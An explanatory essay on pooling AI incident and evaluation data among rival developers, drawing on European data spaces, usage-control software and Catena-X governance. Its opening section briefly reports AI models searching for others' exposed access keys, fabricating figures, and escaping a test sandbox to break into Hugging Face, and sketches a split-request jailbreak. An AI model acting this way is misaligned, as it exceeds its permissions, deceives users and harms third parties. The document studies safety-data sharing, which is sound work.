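# What European industrial data spaces teach about pooling AI incident and evaluation data

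## The problem of sharing safety data between rivals, and what a data space is

A data space is an arrangement in which organisations keep their own data and exchange parts of it directly, under common rules, identity systems and technical standards. European research institutes and manufacturers have spent about a decade developing data spaces, largely because suppliers hold much of the data about a modern product and do not want to hand it over to a central platform.

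Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold a different kind of confidential data: records of their models' failures and capabilities. A failure at one company is often a warning to the others. But the companies are direct competitors, and much of this data stays in-house. Whether institutions like the European data spaces could help companies share it depends on what it contains and why they withhold it.

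### Three kinds of safety data

An incident report is a record of an event in which an AI system caused harm, broke its limits or was attacked. OpenAI published six in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which a model that could not retrieve some earnings data searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for access keys that other people had left exposed. The model then tried to use disposable email accounts and finally made up the figures. An event that could have caused harm but did not is called a near miss, and a record of one can be just as instructive.

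Such a record is also useful to the company's rivals, to attackers and to people who sue it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a highly capable research model, kept for internal use, was responsible for much of the activity, and that the models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in internal software. A rival learns from this that a stronger model exists, and an attacker learns what software the company relies on. A court would be more interested in what the company knew beforehand. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had overlooked or not acted on several earlier signs of trouble, which is the sort of fact that can decide a negligence claim.

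A red-team finding is a weakness that people or programs discover by deliberately trying to make a system fail. For example, a tester might find that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a certain poison, but gives the whole answer when the request is split into harmless-looking parts. An attacker who obtained this finding could use it without further work, and could try the same trick on every other model on the market. A rival could use it to work out what the chatbot's safeguards check for, and a court could use it to establish when the developer learned of the weakness.

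A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields. The Hugging Face break-in began during one, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show their full ability. A rival could learn from the score alone how advanced an unreleased model is. The test questions are also sensitive, because a developer that has seen them can train a model on them, and a good score then means very little. An attacker could use the results to decide which model to steal, and a court might ask why the company released a model that had done so well on a test of dangerous abilities.

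### Why each company waits for the others

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how developers and other bodies handle reports of flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. It named competitive incentives as one cause. Companies can withhold reports even when they would all be better off if everyone shared, as a small example shows.

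Suppose six developers each hold one report. A developer that discloses its report loses 3 units through embarrassment, legal risk or lost advantage, and each of the other five gains 1 unit because it can avoid the same mistake. If all six share, each gains 5 units from the others' reports and loses 3 by disclosing its own, for a net gain of 2. If nobody shares, each gets 0.

If one firm withholds its report while the others share, it still receives 5 and gives up nothing, so it nets 5. If *k* other firms share, a firm nets *k* − 3 by sharing and *k* by withholding, so withholding is better by 3 however many others share. Each firm that withholds also leaves those still sharing worse off. With one holdout, the remaining five firms net 1 each. With two, the remaining four break even, and with three, the firms still sharing lose.

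Economists call this free riding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) identifies it among frontier developers and concludes that they need a way to police one another or share information. The obvious remedy is a club rule that a firm giving no reports gets none. In the example, a firm that withholds would then get 0, while a contributor would net 2.

The club has to know who is withholding, but a company that had no incidents and a company that hid one both submit nothing. Suppose the club detects a hidden incident with probability *p*, in time to exclude the firm before it receives any data. Withholding is then worth 5(1 − *p*) on average, so sharing, which is worth 2, is better only if *p* is above 60%. That rate would be hard to reach for incidents inside a competitor's own laboratory. If the cost of disclosure fell from 3 to 1, a detection rate above 20% would be enough.

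The numbers are invented, and in practice disclosure does not always leave a company worse off. OpenAI published its six reports without being promised anything in return. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards and that the company was acting voluntarily. Because a break-in was already public, OpenAI may well have thought that silence would hurt it more than disclosure. But a company that reports voluntarily also chooses which reports to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many it left out.

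### Three reasons for secrecy

The cost of 3 in the example lumps together several worries that call for different remedies.

One obstacle to sharing is trade secrets. A report may describe a training method, an internal tool or an unreleased product, and its author fears that a rival will exploit the information. A contract that limits how the rival can use the report can help. So can removing the sensitive details, provided that readers can still learn the lesson without them.

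Legal and reputational exposure is different, because the reporting developer fears customers, regulators and plaintiffs, who are not bound by a rival's promise to use the report only for safety work. Removing the developer's name helps more, but there are so few frontier developers that the details of an incident may still identify it. Sharing also carries a legal risk of its own. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the laboratories that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny.

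Some safety information, such as the poison trick, is also an information hazard, meaning that it could help someone cause harm if it spread. Even if every recipient is honest, each additional copy increases the risk of theft. It may be sensible to tell very few people, or to wait until the affected developers have a fix. In this case, secrecy protects the public as well as the company.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons a company has for withholding a given report. OpenAI cites security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations together as grounds for delaying details. Companies also have some incentive to claim that an embarrassing report would be dangerous to release.

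*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) observed that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, while the benefits spread widely. It proposed a neutral third party that would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each developer, collect its private reports and make them anonymous. This is an early sketch of a trusted intermediary, a body that receives data from several parties and releases only agreed results. The paper acknowledged that showing a developer's reports were complete would take further mechanisms. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) added that a developer is especially unlikely to share if it cannot trust its competitors to do the same. It suggested that anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party might encourage sharing until regulators made it compulsory.

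Anonymity makes disclosure less risky in the six-firm example, but if even the third party does not know who sent each report, nobody can exclude the firms that sent none. The 2020 version avoids this problem because the intermediary knows who wrote each report but readers do not.

Much of the proposed infrastructure for sharing safety data has yet to be built. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a dedicated sharing organisation, perhaps modelled on the centres that companies in other industries use to warn each other of cyberattacks. Its suggested projects include reporting frameworks for near misses and ways to share incident details without exposing proprietary information about models.

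### The parts of a data space

Data spaces arose to deal with a similar reluctance to share data in other industries. The Data Spaces Support Centre's *Introduction*, a guide from an EU-funded advisory body, says that the term has no formal legal definition and that its meaning varies slightly with context. In *IDSA Rulebook*, the handbook of the International Data Spaces Association, Steinbuss, Chulani and colleagues (2026) use an international standard's definition of a data space as an "environment enabling trusted data sharing between participating parties", based on agreed governance, policies, vocabularies and protocols. That standard, ISO/IEC's *Cloud computing and distributed platforms — Dataspaces* (2026), reached its final draft in May 2026.

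Suppose a supplier discovers that it has shipped a faulty batch of brake sensors. The supplier and the carmakers that buy from it are the participants in the data space. Participants are organisations, not individuals, and each can provide data, receive it or do both. Every participant runs a connector, which is software for offering data, agreeing terms and carrying out transfers. The supplier uses its connector to add a catalogue entry that describes a file of affected serial numbers but doesn't include the file. Access control, the rules on who may obtain data, can hide even the entry from companies that never bought the part.

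A carmaker finds the entry and asks for the file. Its connector presents a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement about the company that the supplier's connector can check automatically. The offer includes a usage policy, a machine-readable statement of terms such as use for quality investigations only and deletion after ninety days. If the carmaker accepts, the two connectors conclude a contract and the file goes directly from one company to the other. The association writes that "Data does not flow through the Data Space". Some data spaces also allow compute-to-data, where the carmaker would send its analysis to the supplier and get back only the results.

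The terms on deletion and purpose are an example of usage control, the rules on what a recipient may do with data after obtaining it. How far software can enforce them is a separate question. The electronic contract is also only part of the agreement, since Steinbuss and colleagues distinguish the machine-readable version from the legal and business obligations behind it.

A data space also needs a governance authority, often an association of the participants, to decide who may join, which credentials count and what happens when members disagree. The authority also chooses a trust framework, the rules and checks by which participants prove who they are and which requirements they meet. It need not operate any central service. Steinbuss and colleagues prefer that participants check one another's credentials directly. They allow for a single operating company but warn that it creates a single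 point of failure.

### European origins

The term "data space" comes from database research of the mid-2000s, where it described a way of working with data that stayed in its original places and formats. The industrial version began in Germany in 2015, when the federal research ministry funded a project at Fraunhofer, a network of applied-research institutes. The association that now publishes the *Rulebook* followed in 2016. In 2019 the German and French governments launched Gaia-X, which extended the idea to cloud infrastructure. A year later the European Commission included common data spaces in its data strategy, planning ten in fields such as energy, health and mobility. The car industry founded Catena-X in 2021. *Data Spaces as a Collective Action* (Otto, 2024) reports that carmakers make only about 25% of a car themselves. They therefore need data from other companies to trace a defect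 or add up a carbon footprint, which helps to explain their interest. Common standards have come late. *New Standard Building Trust for Data Sharing in Europe* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) announced the first European standard on trusted data transactions, which mostly settles terminology.

### Compared with a database or a confidentiality agreement

A central database puts everyone's records in one place under one operator. *The Common European Data Spaces and the Data Spaces Support Centre* (Cecconi, 2023) distinguishes a data space from a data lake, which is a large common store of raw data. A developer that would never upload its AI incident reports to a common store might offer some of them to chosen recipients. But Brundage and colleagues wanted researchers to search the collected incidents for patterns, and in a data space nobody holds the collection. The participants would have to appoint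 an intermediary to receive the reports, or let someone run an analysis at each company in turn. A data space is also not automatically safer for hazardous material, because each recipient who downloads a report makes another copy of it.

The other familiar tool is a confidentiality agreement between two companies. It is quick to set up and can be as strict as the pair likes, but six developers would need fifteen such agreements to connect everyone, and a seventh would bring the total to twenty-one. A data space replaces much of that negotiation with one rulebook, though each transfer still ends in a contract between two parties. On the figures used above, swapping reports in pairs also leaves a firm worse off, because it loses 3 by disclosing and gains only 1 in return, unless it loses much less by telling one partner than by telling five.

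Neither tool solves the problem of the hidden report, and nor does an ordinary data space. A carmaker that has bought a batch of sensors knows that its supplier must hold data about them, and can make the data a condition of the next order. AI developers do not buy incidents from their rivals, so they have neither that knowledge nor that bargaining power. Data spaces also rest on data sovereignty, the provider's ability to decide who uses its data and on what terms, which Steinbuss and colleagues take to include the freedom not to share at all. An association of AI developers could write a duty to report into its membership rules and expel those who break it. This would remove a choice that the European schemes were designed to protect, and the association would still need a way to discover incidents that no member had entered in a catalogue.

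## Connectors and usage control: what software can enforce after data is sent

A developer that shares a safety record still has to worry about what the recipient will do with it. In *Usage Control in the International Data Spaces*, published by the International Data Spaces Association, Eitel, Jung and colleagues (2021) observed that a recipient who has passed the access checks can alter, copy and pass on the data at will. They presented usage control as the remedy, in which software at the recipient's end is supposed to keep applying the provider's terms after the data arrives.

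Suppose a developer has found that one of its safeguards fails against a certain kind of disguised request. It writes a record that describes the failure in general terms, without the prompts that trigger it, and offers the record to other developers on four conditions:

- Only members of the data space may have it.
- Recipients may use it only to improve their own safeguards.
- Recipients must delete it after 90 days.
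- Recipients may not pass it on.

### From catalogue to transfer

The two companies' connectors would communicate through the Dataspace Protocol, a set of message formats and rules that lets connectors from different makers work together. It covers catalogues, contract negotiation and the control of transfers.

The recipient's connector first sends a catalogue request, and the provider's connector returns a list of datasets. In IDSA's model, each dataset has at least one offer containing the usage policy, and the catalogue names a connector from which the recipient can obtain the data. Even a short catalogue entry can reveal sensitive information. From a title such as "failure of chemistry filter", rivals can learn that the filter failed. IDSA describes two approaches that the protocol allows. The provider can list everything and check credentials during the negotiation, or it can require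 proof of membership with the catalogue request and omit whatever the requester may not see. A developer with embarrassing incidents to report would presumably choose the second. Each data space has to decide what counts as proof, because the protocol does not specify it.

The recipient's connector starts the negotiation by sending a contract request that refers to the offer. It can propose different terms, such as 180 days instead of 90, and the provider can reply with a new offer. When the provider agrees, it sends the complete agreement, which includes a timestamp and an identifier and names both parties and the dataset. The recipient can get the data only after its connector sends back a verification and the provider's connector confirms. IDSA's *Specification*, written for the 2024 version of the protocol, calls the successive states requested, offered, accepted, agreed, verified and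 finalized. The other side must acknowledge each message before the negotiation moves on, and either side can end the negotiation. If the two connectors end up in different states, they have to start again.

The recipient can now request the transfer. In Eclipse Dataspace Components, a widely used open-source toolkit for building connectors, the agreement works as a token that gives one named participant access to one dataset. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Protocol* explains that the protocol controls the transfer process but leaves the movement of data to ordinary internet protocols. Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Policy Monitor* describes how the provider's side also checks during a transfer whether the policy still holds. The provider can therefore cut off a continuous feed of factory data if the recipient loses its certification, but a two-page record transfers too quickly for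 this check to help.

Logging is not one of the protocol's three parts, but IDSA's older, broader reference architecture includes a clearing house, a service that records transactions. In an example from IDSA's *Policy Enforcement*, the recipient's connector reports each use of the data to this service.

All of the protocol's messages pass directly between the two connectors. The governing association can require participants to support the enforcement of particular policies, according to a version of the protocol's terminology that NATO has published. But the association takes no part in the negotiations, and unless its rules require members to log their dealings, it never sees who asked for a record, what terms they proposed, whether the provider refused or what the record contained.

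An association of AI developers that never held its members' findings could not leak them, which would reassure members. But it also could not tell which members had contributed, so it could not enforce the rule that firms must submit reports to receive them. To do that, it would have to require members to log at least the existence of each agreement.

### The state of the standards

IDSA governed the protocol until 2024, when the Eclipse Dataspace Working Group took over. The group is part of the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, and considers the 2025 version of its *Dataspace Protocol* the stable one. The foundation released it as version 1.0.0 in July 2025 and issued version 1.0.2 on 10 September 2026. In *The Eclipse Dataspace Working Group (EDWG) advances two open protocols* (2025), the foundation announced that it would submit the protocol for international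 standardisation, along with a companion protocol for checking credentials. The resulting draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Eclipse Dataspace Protocol (DSP)* (2025), adopts version 1.0.0. The draft was still out for a vote when IDSA published *Standardization is shaping the future of data spaces* in September 2026, and IDSA expected the standard to be published late that year.

IDSA expected the first part of ISO/IEC 20151, the standard that defines a data space, to come out in 2026 as well. It sets out concepts and characteristics and, according to Castellvi's *Standardization in data spaces* (2026), does not prescribe an architecture or technology. DIN, the German standards body, records in *Cloud computing and distributed platforms* (2026) that work on a second part, on trust frameworks, began in June 2026.

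These standards should help connectors find each other's offers and agree on terms. They do much less to control what happens to a file after it arrives. IDSA itself lists usage-control policies as one area where the standards still have gaps.

### Writing the conditions as a policy

Connectors need the four conditions in machine-readable form. Most European data spaces use the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) calls the de facto standard. ODRL's designers originally intended it for expressing licences. An ODRL policy is a set of rules, each of which allows an action (a permission), forbids one (a prohibition) or requires one (a duty). A rule can also have constraints, each made up of a quantity, a comparison and a value.

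A sample policy in *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (2023) shows how this works. It includes a duty whose action is "delete", with the constraint that the date must be earlier than a given day. The same policy limits how much data the recipient can acquire and requires the recipient to anonymise it. For the safeguard record, with an agreement concluded on 1 December 2026, the rules might look roughly like this:

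| Condition | Rule | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Members only | Permission to use | Recipient holds a valid membership credential |
| Safeguards only | Permission to use | Purpose equals "safeguard improvement" |
| Deletion after 90 days | Duty to delete | By 1 March 2027 |
| No onward sharing | Prohibition on distributing | None |

Some data spaces separate the rule about who may have the data from the rules about how they may use it. In Catena-X's *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange*, for instance, an offer consists of one dataset, one access policy and one usage policy. The membership condition would go into the access policy and the other three conditions into the usage policy.

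Even the deletion rule, which looks like the most mechanical of the four, requires a decision about how to set the deadline. A fixed date can leave a recipient who signs late with only a few weeks to use the data. A 90-day period is fairer, but the parties have to agree whether it starts at signing or at download. *A Survey of Dataspace Connector Implementations* (2023) found that ODRL and its derivatives give too little guidance on conditions involving time, place and quantity.

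The purpose rule is even harder to enforce, because "safeguard improvement" is only a label until the members define it, and they could easily disagree. One company might think it covers training a new filter on the record, while another might think it covers checking whether a rival's product has the same weakness. A connector can check that two labels match, but the members have to agree outside the software on what the label means.

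Usage policies also have to be written correctly. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* describes manual policy configuration as a significant barrier to adoption and proposes a system that lets non-experts work with a connector in ordinary language. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, worry about handing too much of this work to AI agents. They argue that publication is the act that matters for security, because connectors will enforce whatever policy has been published, and they want a human to approve it first. If a drafting tool left out the ban on onward sharing, the recipient could accept an offer without one.

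### How a connector is meant to apply a policy

In the IDS design, as Eitel and colleagues describe it, an enforcement component intercepts data on its way to a program or storage system and sends a description of the attempted use to a decision component. The decision component checks this description against the policy. If it needs a fact that the request does not contain, such as the machine's location, it queries an information service. It may also trigger a further action, such as writing a log entry or sending an email. It then returns its decision, and the enforcement component lets the data through, blocks it or changes it, for example by blurring the faces in a picture.

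IDSA's *Policy Enforcement* describes an example policy that allows use only while the recipient's connector is in the EU and requires a log entry for each use. When a program requests the data, the decision component looks up the connector's location. If the connector is in the EU, the enforcement component releases the data unchanged, and another component sends a record of the use to the clearing house.

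Limits on the purpose of data use are harder to enforce, because software can't observe a purpose. Eitel and colleagues discuss a supplier that warns a carmaker about delivery disruptions and, in doing so, reveals the names of its own suppliers. The carmaker could then buy from those companies directly. The supplier therefore wants to let the carmaker use the names to manage risks but not for purchasing, and to require it to delete the data after 14 days. The connector would enforce the limit on purpose by passing the data only to the carmaker's supplier-management system. This replaces a rule about why someone uses the data with a rule about which program receives it. That is a reasonable substitute if the carmaker's buyers can't access that system and don't get the names from anyone who can.

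All of this software runs on the recipient's computers, so a provider's server cannot make a recipient delete anything. Eitel and colleagues write that usage control "does not establish trust in an endpoint" but builds on trust that already exists, and that its guarantees hold only on highly trusted platforms. *A Survey of Dataspace Connector Implementations* likewise concludes that usage control works only if the recipient has installed the mechanisms for it.

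### What happens to each of the four conditions

Membership is the only one of the four conditions that software can enforce completely before the transfer. The provider's connector checks the recipient's credential and sends nothing if it is missing or invalid. The same check can cover the recipient's equipment. Eitel and colleagues mention providers that would release data only to connectors with a particular security chip and isolated applications. But the credential belongs to an organisation, so it does not limit which of its employees read the record.

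Before the transfer, a connector can only make the recipient accept the restriction to safeguard work. On a certified system at the recipient's end, software could also limit the record to the safeguard team's tools and log who viewed it. This would keep the file out of the product team's folders. It wouldn't stop a safeguard engineer from mentioning the failure to a colleague who is planning next year's product, or a sales team from hinting to a customer that a competitor's filter is weak. The contract would have to prohibit such disclosures, and an auditor would struggle to find any trace of them.

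Deletion also depends on the recipient's system. A certified connector can delete its own copy on the due date. The provider can also encrypt the record and attach the policy, so that only a system that guarantees the terms can decrypt it. Eitel and colleagues call this a sticky policy. But the provider has to rely on the recipient's promise to find and destroy copies that have left the controlled system, such as an exported file, a backup, a screenshot or an engineer's notes.

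If a recipient trains a filter on the record, the filter will still exist after the 90 days. The provider is unlikely to want it deleted, since it shared the record to help recipients build such filters. But a model trained on the record may retain some of its content, so the parties would need to say whether keeping the model counts as keeping a copy of the record.

The ban on onward sharing works in much the same way. A certified system can refuse to send the file to any outside address, and Eitel and colleagues list a rule that would keep data from leaving the connector for an external system. They compare usage control with existing office software that prevents people from pasting protected text into an unapproved program. Such tools are good at stopping careless leaks, but someone who wants to leak the record can photograph the screen or, since the record is only a general description,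 repeat it aloud.

### What existing connectors enforce

Much of the software now in use may lack even the file-level controls. Lee and Lee examined what is enforced by Eclipse Dataspace Components, the reference implementation in Catena-X. The toolkit can check tokens, authorise transfers and end a transfer under way. It has no component that alters data to satisfy a duty, and the ODRL specification does not assign that job to anyone. A duty to anonymise data or delete it after thirty days is therefore declared but not enforced by the software. Lee and Lee say recipients honour such duties because they are organisations that have signed a contract and can be sued.

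If the two developers used this toolkit unmodified, the connector would enforce the membership condition, and the other three conditions would exist only as text in an agreement. Lee and Lee also report, however, that systems in the IDS tradition enforce duties in production, and they propose an extra component that would work alongside the Eclipse connector to carry out duties. Fraunhofer institutes have developed several enforcement technologies, which Eitel and colleagues compare. But a provider cannot assume that a recipient has installed one of them just because both companies' connectors use the same protocol.

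Other projects set similar limits on what software enforces. The EU-funded project DS2 has a module that evaluates policies before any data moves. When software cannot enforce a rule automatically, the module logs it with the contract, and some rules may need a person to act on them. IDSA's *Enhancing data protection with usage control* says that some parts of a policy need organisational management, and it lets participants choose their own enforcement technology.

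This work is about what software can do. It is much harder to find field studies of whether companies in a working data space delete data on time or stick to the agreed purpose. Recipients may almost always comply because they value the relationship and fear legal action, or they may often forget. Without such studies, there is little basis for saying how well contracts make up for the missing software.

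### Sovereignty over something that people have read

Eitel and colleagues say data sovereignty aims to give the owner "full control over her data", including control over how the recipient uses it. IDSA now makes a similar case to people who work on AI. *Sharing data better makes AI work better and vice versa* (Turkmayali, 2026) says that usage policies make the terms of access "explicit and enforceable". It reports working pilots in which companies train a shared model, draw on one another's data when a model answers a question, or let their AI agents carry out a task together. *Data spaces provide the governance layer AI needs* (Turkmayali, 2026) adds that a data space records what its participants exchanged, under which policies and for what purpose. It also says that a data space cannot make a model fair or a dataset unbiased, and only lets people check things such as the data's origin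 and permitted uses.

The claim that policies make terms explicit seems right. Two developers filling in the table above would discover disagreements that a vague confidentiality clause might have hidden for years. Whether software can also enforce the terms depends a good deal on what the companies are sharing. Someone who has only glanced at a file with the serial numbers of 50,000 faulty brake sensors can do little with it, so deleting the file on time takes away most of what the recipient had. But a safeguard failure may fit into one sentence, and an engineer who has read it will probably remember it long after the 90 days have passed.

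The car industry has the same problem, since a sub-supplier's name is just as easy to remember. A carmaker could delete the file after 14 days, as agreed, and then approach the sub-supplier directly. But the supplier would probably notice the lost orders and could retaliate in the next negotiation, whereas an AI developer might never learn that a rival had used its finding to plan a product.

Despite this problem, the provider keeps sovereignty in the more modest sense of deciding who receives the data and on what terms. It cannot fully control how the data is used, at least for findings that people have to read. The developer in the example keeps more control by leaving the working prompts out of the record than by any condition it attaches afterwards.

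A team that has to repair a safeguard normally needs to read the finding to understand how the safeguard failed. For some other purposes, such as finding out whether a second model has the same weakness, a yes or no might be enough. Compute-to-data could provide that answer without anyone reading the finding, and Turkmayali notes that EU law already requires this method for secondary uses of health data.

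### Attested hardware, logs and penalties

Supporters of the IDS design know that the recipient's computer is the weak point. Fraunhofer's *Definition of usage policies* maintains that trusted and attestable components let a provider enforce its requirements even on other companies' machines. Attestation relies on a processor that can run software in an isolated area, which the machine's operating system can neither read nor change. The processor signs a report on the software loaded there. The provider's connector could request this report before releasing the record, and withhold the record if the recipient's software lacked the deletion rule.

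Attestation is a serious answer to the worry that a recipient will switch the controls off. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that an attestation report establishes that the remote machine started with the approved software inside a genuine isolated environment. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the environment, whether the list of approved software is up to date and how far the provider trusts the manufacturer's signing system. Renting the hardware from a cloud company can weaken the evidence. Attestation is supposed to let users check a machine without relying on the company that runs it, but *SoK* (2025), a review of these services, found that public clouds don't fully achieve this.

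With sound hardware, the developer could be fairly confident that the recipient's connector would delete its copy of the record and refuse to forward it. The connector still could not stop people who had read the record from remembering or sharing it, because the contents leave the protected area once the recipient's engineers can display them on a screen.

Eitel and colleagues see usage control partly as a way to audit recipients, because its logs provide evidence that they have used the data as agreed. If the safeguard record turned up on a public forum, a log of who had opened it would narrow the search for the source. Some people might also be more careful if they knew the system recorded their names. However, a log written on the recipient's machine is only as reliable as that machine, and it cannot show whether someone described the data in conversation. The log is also proof that the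 recipient knew about a weakness on a certain date, which could count against the recipient if it does nothing and someone is harmed.

That leaves contractual penalties, which apply to people's conduct as well as to files. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain from breaking the agreement. Suppose that misusing a finding would be worth $5 million to a rival. If the provider could detect and prove the misuse one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. At one time in fifty, it would have to exceed $250 million, and a developer might well refuse to sign an agreement that exposed it to such a sum because of one indiscreet employee. Attestation and logs make copying easier to prove, which reduces the penalty needed to deter it. They help much less with ideas that people remember, because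 misuse of those is likely to remain hard to prove.

IDSA's *Policies*, part of its rulebook, recommends matching the protection to the data. For low-value data, a system that guarantees control costs too much, and it is enough to monitor use and rely on the contract if something goes wrong. Very sensitive data justifies the expense of stronger protection. A general description of a safeguard failure might reasonably be shared under a contract with some monitoring, because a leak would embarrass the developer without helping attackers much. But attackers could use the prompts that trigger the failure the day they leaked, long before a court ruled on the breach, so a developer would have good reason to insist on attested systems for them, or to withhold them until other companies had fixed the same weakness.

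## Catena-X: how the car industry governs data exchange

Where software can't enforce the terms on shared data, companies have to rely on contracts and on an association that can exclude them. Catena-X, the car industry's data space, has worked out both in some detail. It went live in October 2023, and carmakers and suppliers use it to find the causes of defects, among other things. Hagen Heubach, a manager at the software company SAP and a member of the association's board, said in an SAP article (2025), "Neither manufacturers nor suppliers like to talk about possible defects."

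### Who does what

Suppose the supplier with the faulty brake sensors sends its list of serial numbers to a carmaker through Catena-X. The association wrote the rules for the exchange, and its members agreed on the technical standards, but it does not receive the list. The supplier and the carmaker hold the data themselves. Cofinity-X, a company in Cologne, runs the core services. When the supplier and the carmaker registered, Cofinity-X checked that they were legitimate and gave each a business partner number and the credentials that its connector presents. Independent auditors tested the software against the association's standards.

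The association chooses the operator of some core services by tender, and its board elects the winner by an absolute majority. An operator that behaves unfairly can lose its licence. In October 2025, Cofinity-X (2025) announced that the association had extended its mandate by two years, to 2028. By that October, Cofinity-X's marketplace offered more than 50 certified applications and qualified services.

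Cofinity-X sells some of its own applications on that marketplace, so it competes with software companies that depend on it for registration and for a place to sell. The association expects other marketplaces to open. For now, companies exchange data directly with each other, but they all register through Cofinity-X. This kind of centralisation may be common. *Establishing and governing data ecosystems at the crossroads of centralization and decentralization* (Kernstock, Harms and colleagues, 2025) examined four data ecosystems and found that decentralised designs became more centralised in operation as they matured.

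Six AI developers already know who the others are and could probably manage without an operating company, but they would still need someone independent to audit the software.

### From the operating model to a single contract

*How*, the governance chapter of the Catena-X association's operating model, sorts rules by "flight level". Rules at higher levels apply more widely, and lower-level rules must be consistent with them.

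| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| 30,000 feet | Operating model, "10 Golden Rules" and the list of countries whose companies may join |
| 20,000 feet | Data Exchange Governance and standard usage policies |
| 10,000 feet | Guidance on offering data |
| 5,000 feet | Guidance on using data and concluding contracts |

The rules at the top level bind every participant, and the association intends to move the Data Exchange Governance to that level soon. Two companies can add their own terms at a lower level, and many already have a supply contract that covers some of the same matters, but they cannot use a private contract to opt out of the common rules.

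Members also accept that the common rules will change. According to Catena-X's *Why*, the introduction to the operating model, each update applies to existing participants without their individual approval. But if the association or a company changes the terms for a data exchange, the new terms apply only to later contracts, and data already exchanged stays under the old ones. An association of AI developers would do well to copy this rule for data contracts, because a developer that had shared a red-team finding for safeguard work would not want a committee to widen the permitted purposes a year later.

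### When a certificate lapses

Each certificate applies to a particular release of the Catena-X standards. When the association publishes a new release, a company that sells, for example, a certified application for analysing defects has until that release goes live to prepare for certification. Old and new versions have to work side by side for a time. If the old release expires and the company has no certificate for a later one, it loses its certified status and the association removes it from the data space. Its customers would presumably have to switch to another product, because any application that passes data to other Catena-X users needs a certificate. In-house software also needs one if the exchange of data along several tiers of the supply chain depends on it.

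Lapsed certificates are easy to spot because the association keeps a public list of participants and certificates, with issue and expiry dates. Auditors have five working days to supply the details of a new certificate.

To detect misuse of data, the association relies on participants to report violations to a confidential mailbox. As of the latest preview of the operating model, it was still working out how to handle the reports. It can withdraw an offender's certificate or exclude the company from the data space, though it says it will refine these penalties. The association's chairman, Oliver Ganser of BMW, said in *Catena-X* (2025), a special issue of the German trade magazine automotiveIT, that a few companies were trying to interpret the system creatively in their own favour. He promised stronger governance in response.

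*CX-Titan*, the notes to a 2026 Catena-X release, records that the association no longer requires participants to demonstrate that their data exchange creates value, because "this cannot be verified". A group of AI developers would also have trouble verifying that members report every serious incident, but it could hardly drop that requirement, since collecting those reports would be its purpose.

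### The standard terms

Catena-X's *Data Exchange Governance* (30 September 2025) sets the default terms on which participants exchange data. Every company must agree to it before exchanging any data through a registered connector.

The recipient may use the data only for the agreed purposes, unless the contract terms provide otherwise. Companies can choose from the association's predefined purposes, write their own, or refer to an existing contract by its number. The predefined list partly addresses the problem of vague labels such as "safeguard improvement". A committee can settle the meaning of each purpose once, so companies don't have to do so for every exchange, although they still have to trust each other to follow the agreed meaning.

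Providers supply data "as is" and "as available", and unless the parties agree otherwise, they have no obligation to ensure its quality or completeness. This makes sense for a supplier that would otherwise hesitate to share imperfect production data for fear of a legal claim. It would suit incident reports less well, because a developer could describe what its model did, leave out the warnings its staff had ignored, and still meet the default terms. An AI association would need to specify what a report must contain.

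A recipient may also pass data to affiliated companies, as German company law defines them, if the agreed purpose requires it and the recipient ensures that they follow the rules. Companies can restrict this to named affiliates or regions. The default is convenient for a car manufacturer with dozens of subsidiaries. But if a rival sent Google DeepMind a safety finding on these terms, other companies owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, might be entitled to see it, so the rival would probably want to switch the default off.

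Leaving Catena-X doesn't end a company's existing data contracts. The parties decide how long a contract lasts and whether the recipient must return or delete the data, unless the association has made a particular term mandatory. So an AI developer could join a club on similar terms, collect the other members' reports for a year and then leave, still entitled to use what it had received. The club could prevent this with a mandatory deletion clause, although the developer's engineers would remember much of what they had read.

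German law governs the contracts. Unless the parties agree otherwise, disputes go to a court at the provider's registered office. A Spanish supplier whose French customer misused its data could therefore sue in Spain, under German law. The rule on courts favours the company that took the risk of sharing its data, which seems a good way to encourage sharing.

### One step up, one step down

By default, participants may exchange data only with their existing customers and suppliers, which Catena-X calls the one-up/one-down principle. Suppose a chipmaker sells to a camera maker, which sells to a carmaker. The camera maker can exchange data with both, but the carmaker can't exchange data directly with the chipmaker. Nor can it ask a rival carmaker whether the same camera has failed in that company's vehicles.

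An exception is allowed only if the contract terms provide for it and each company involved has assessed whether that particular exchange is legal. The principle is partly a precaution under competition law. It also lets the camera maker avoid disclosing who its own suppliers are.

New laws are putting pressure on the one-up/one-down principle because they require companies to know about forced labour, deforestation or emissions several steps down the supply chain. In October 2026 the association invited members to join a working group on the problem. Catena-X's *New Working Group "N-Tier Data & Supply Chain Network Transparency"* describes the group's task as allowing legitimate visibility beyond direct partners while preserving one-up/one-down. It says a "Need-to-Know" should not turn into a general "Right-to-See". The group will assess uses including incident response, and designs including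 a trusted third party. The car industry is therefore considering an intermediary for cases where the people who need the information are not the provider's customers.

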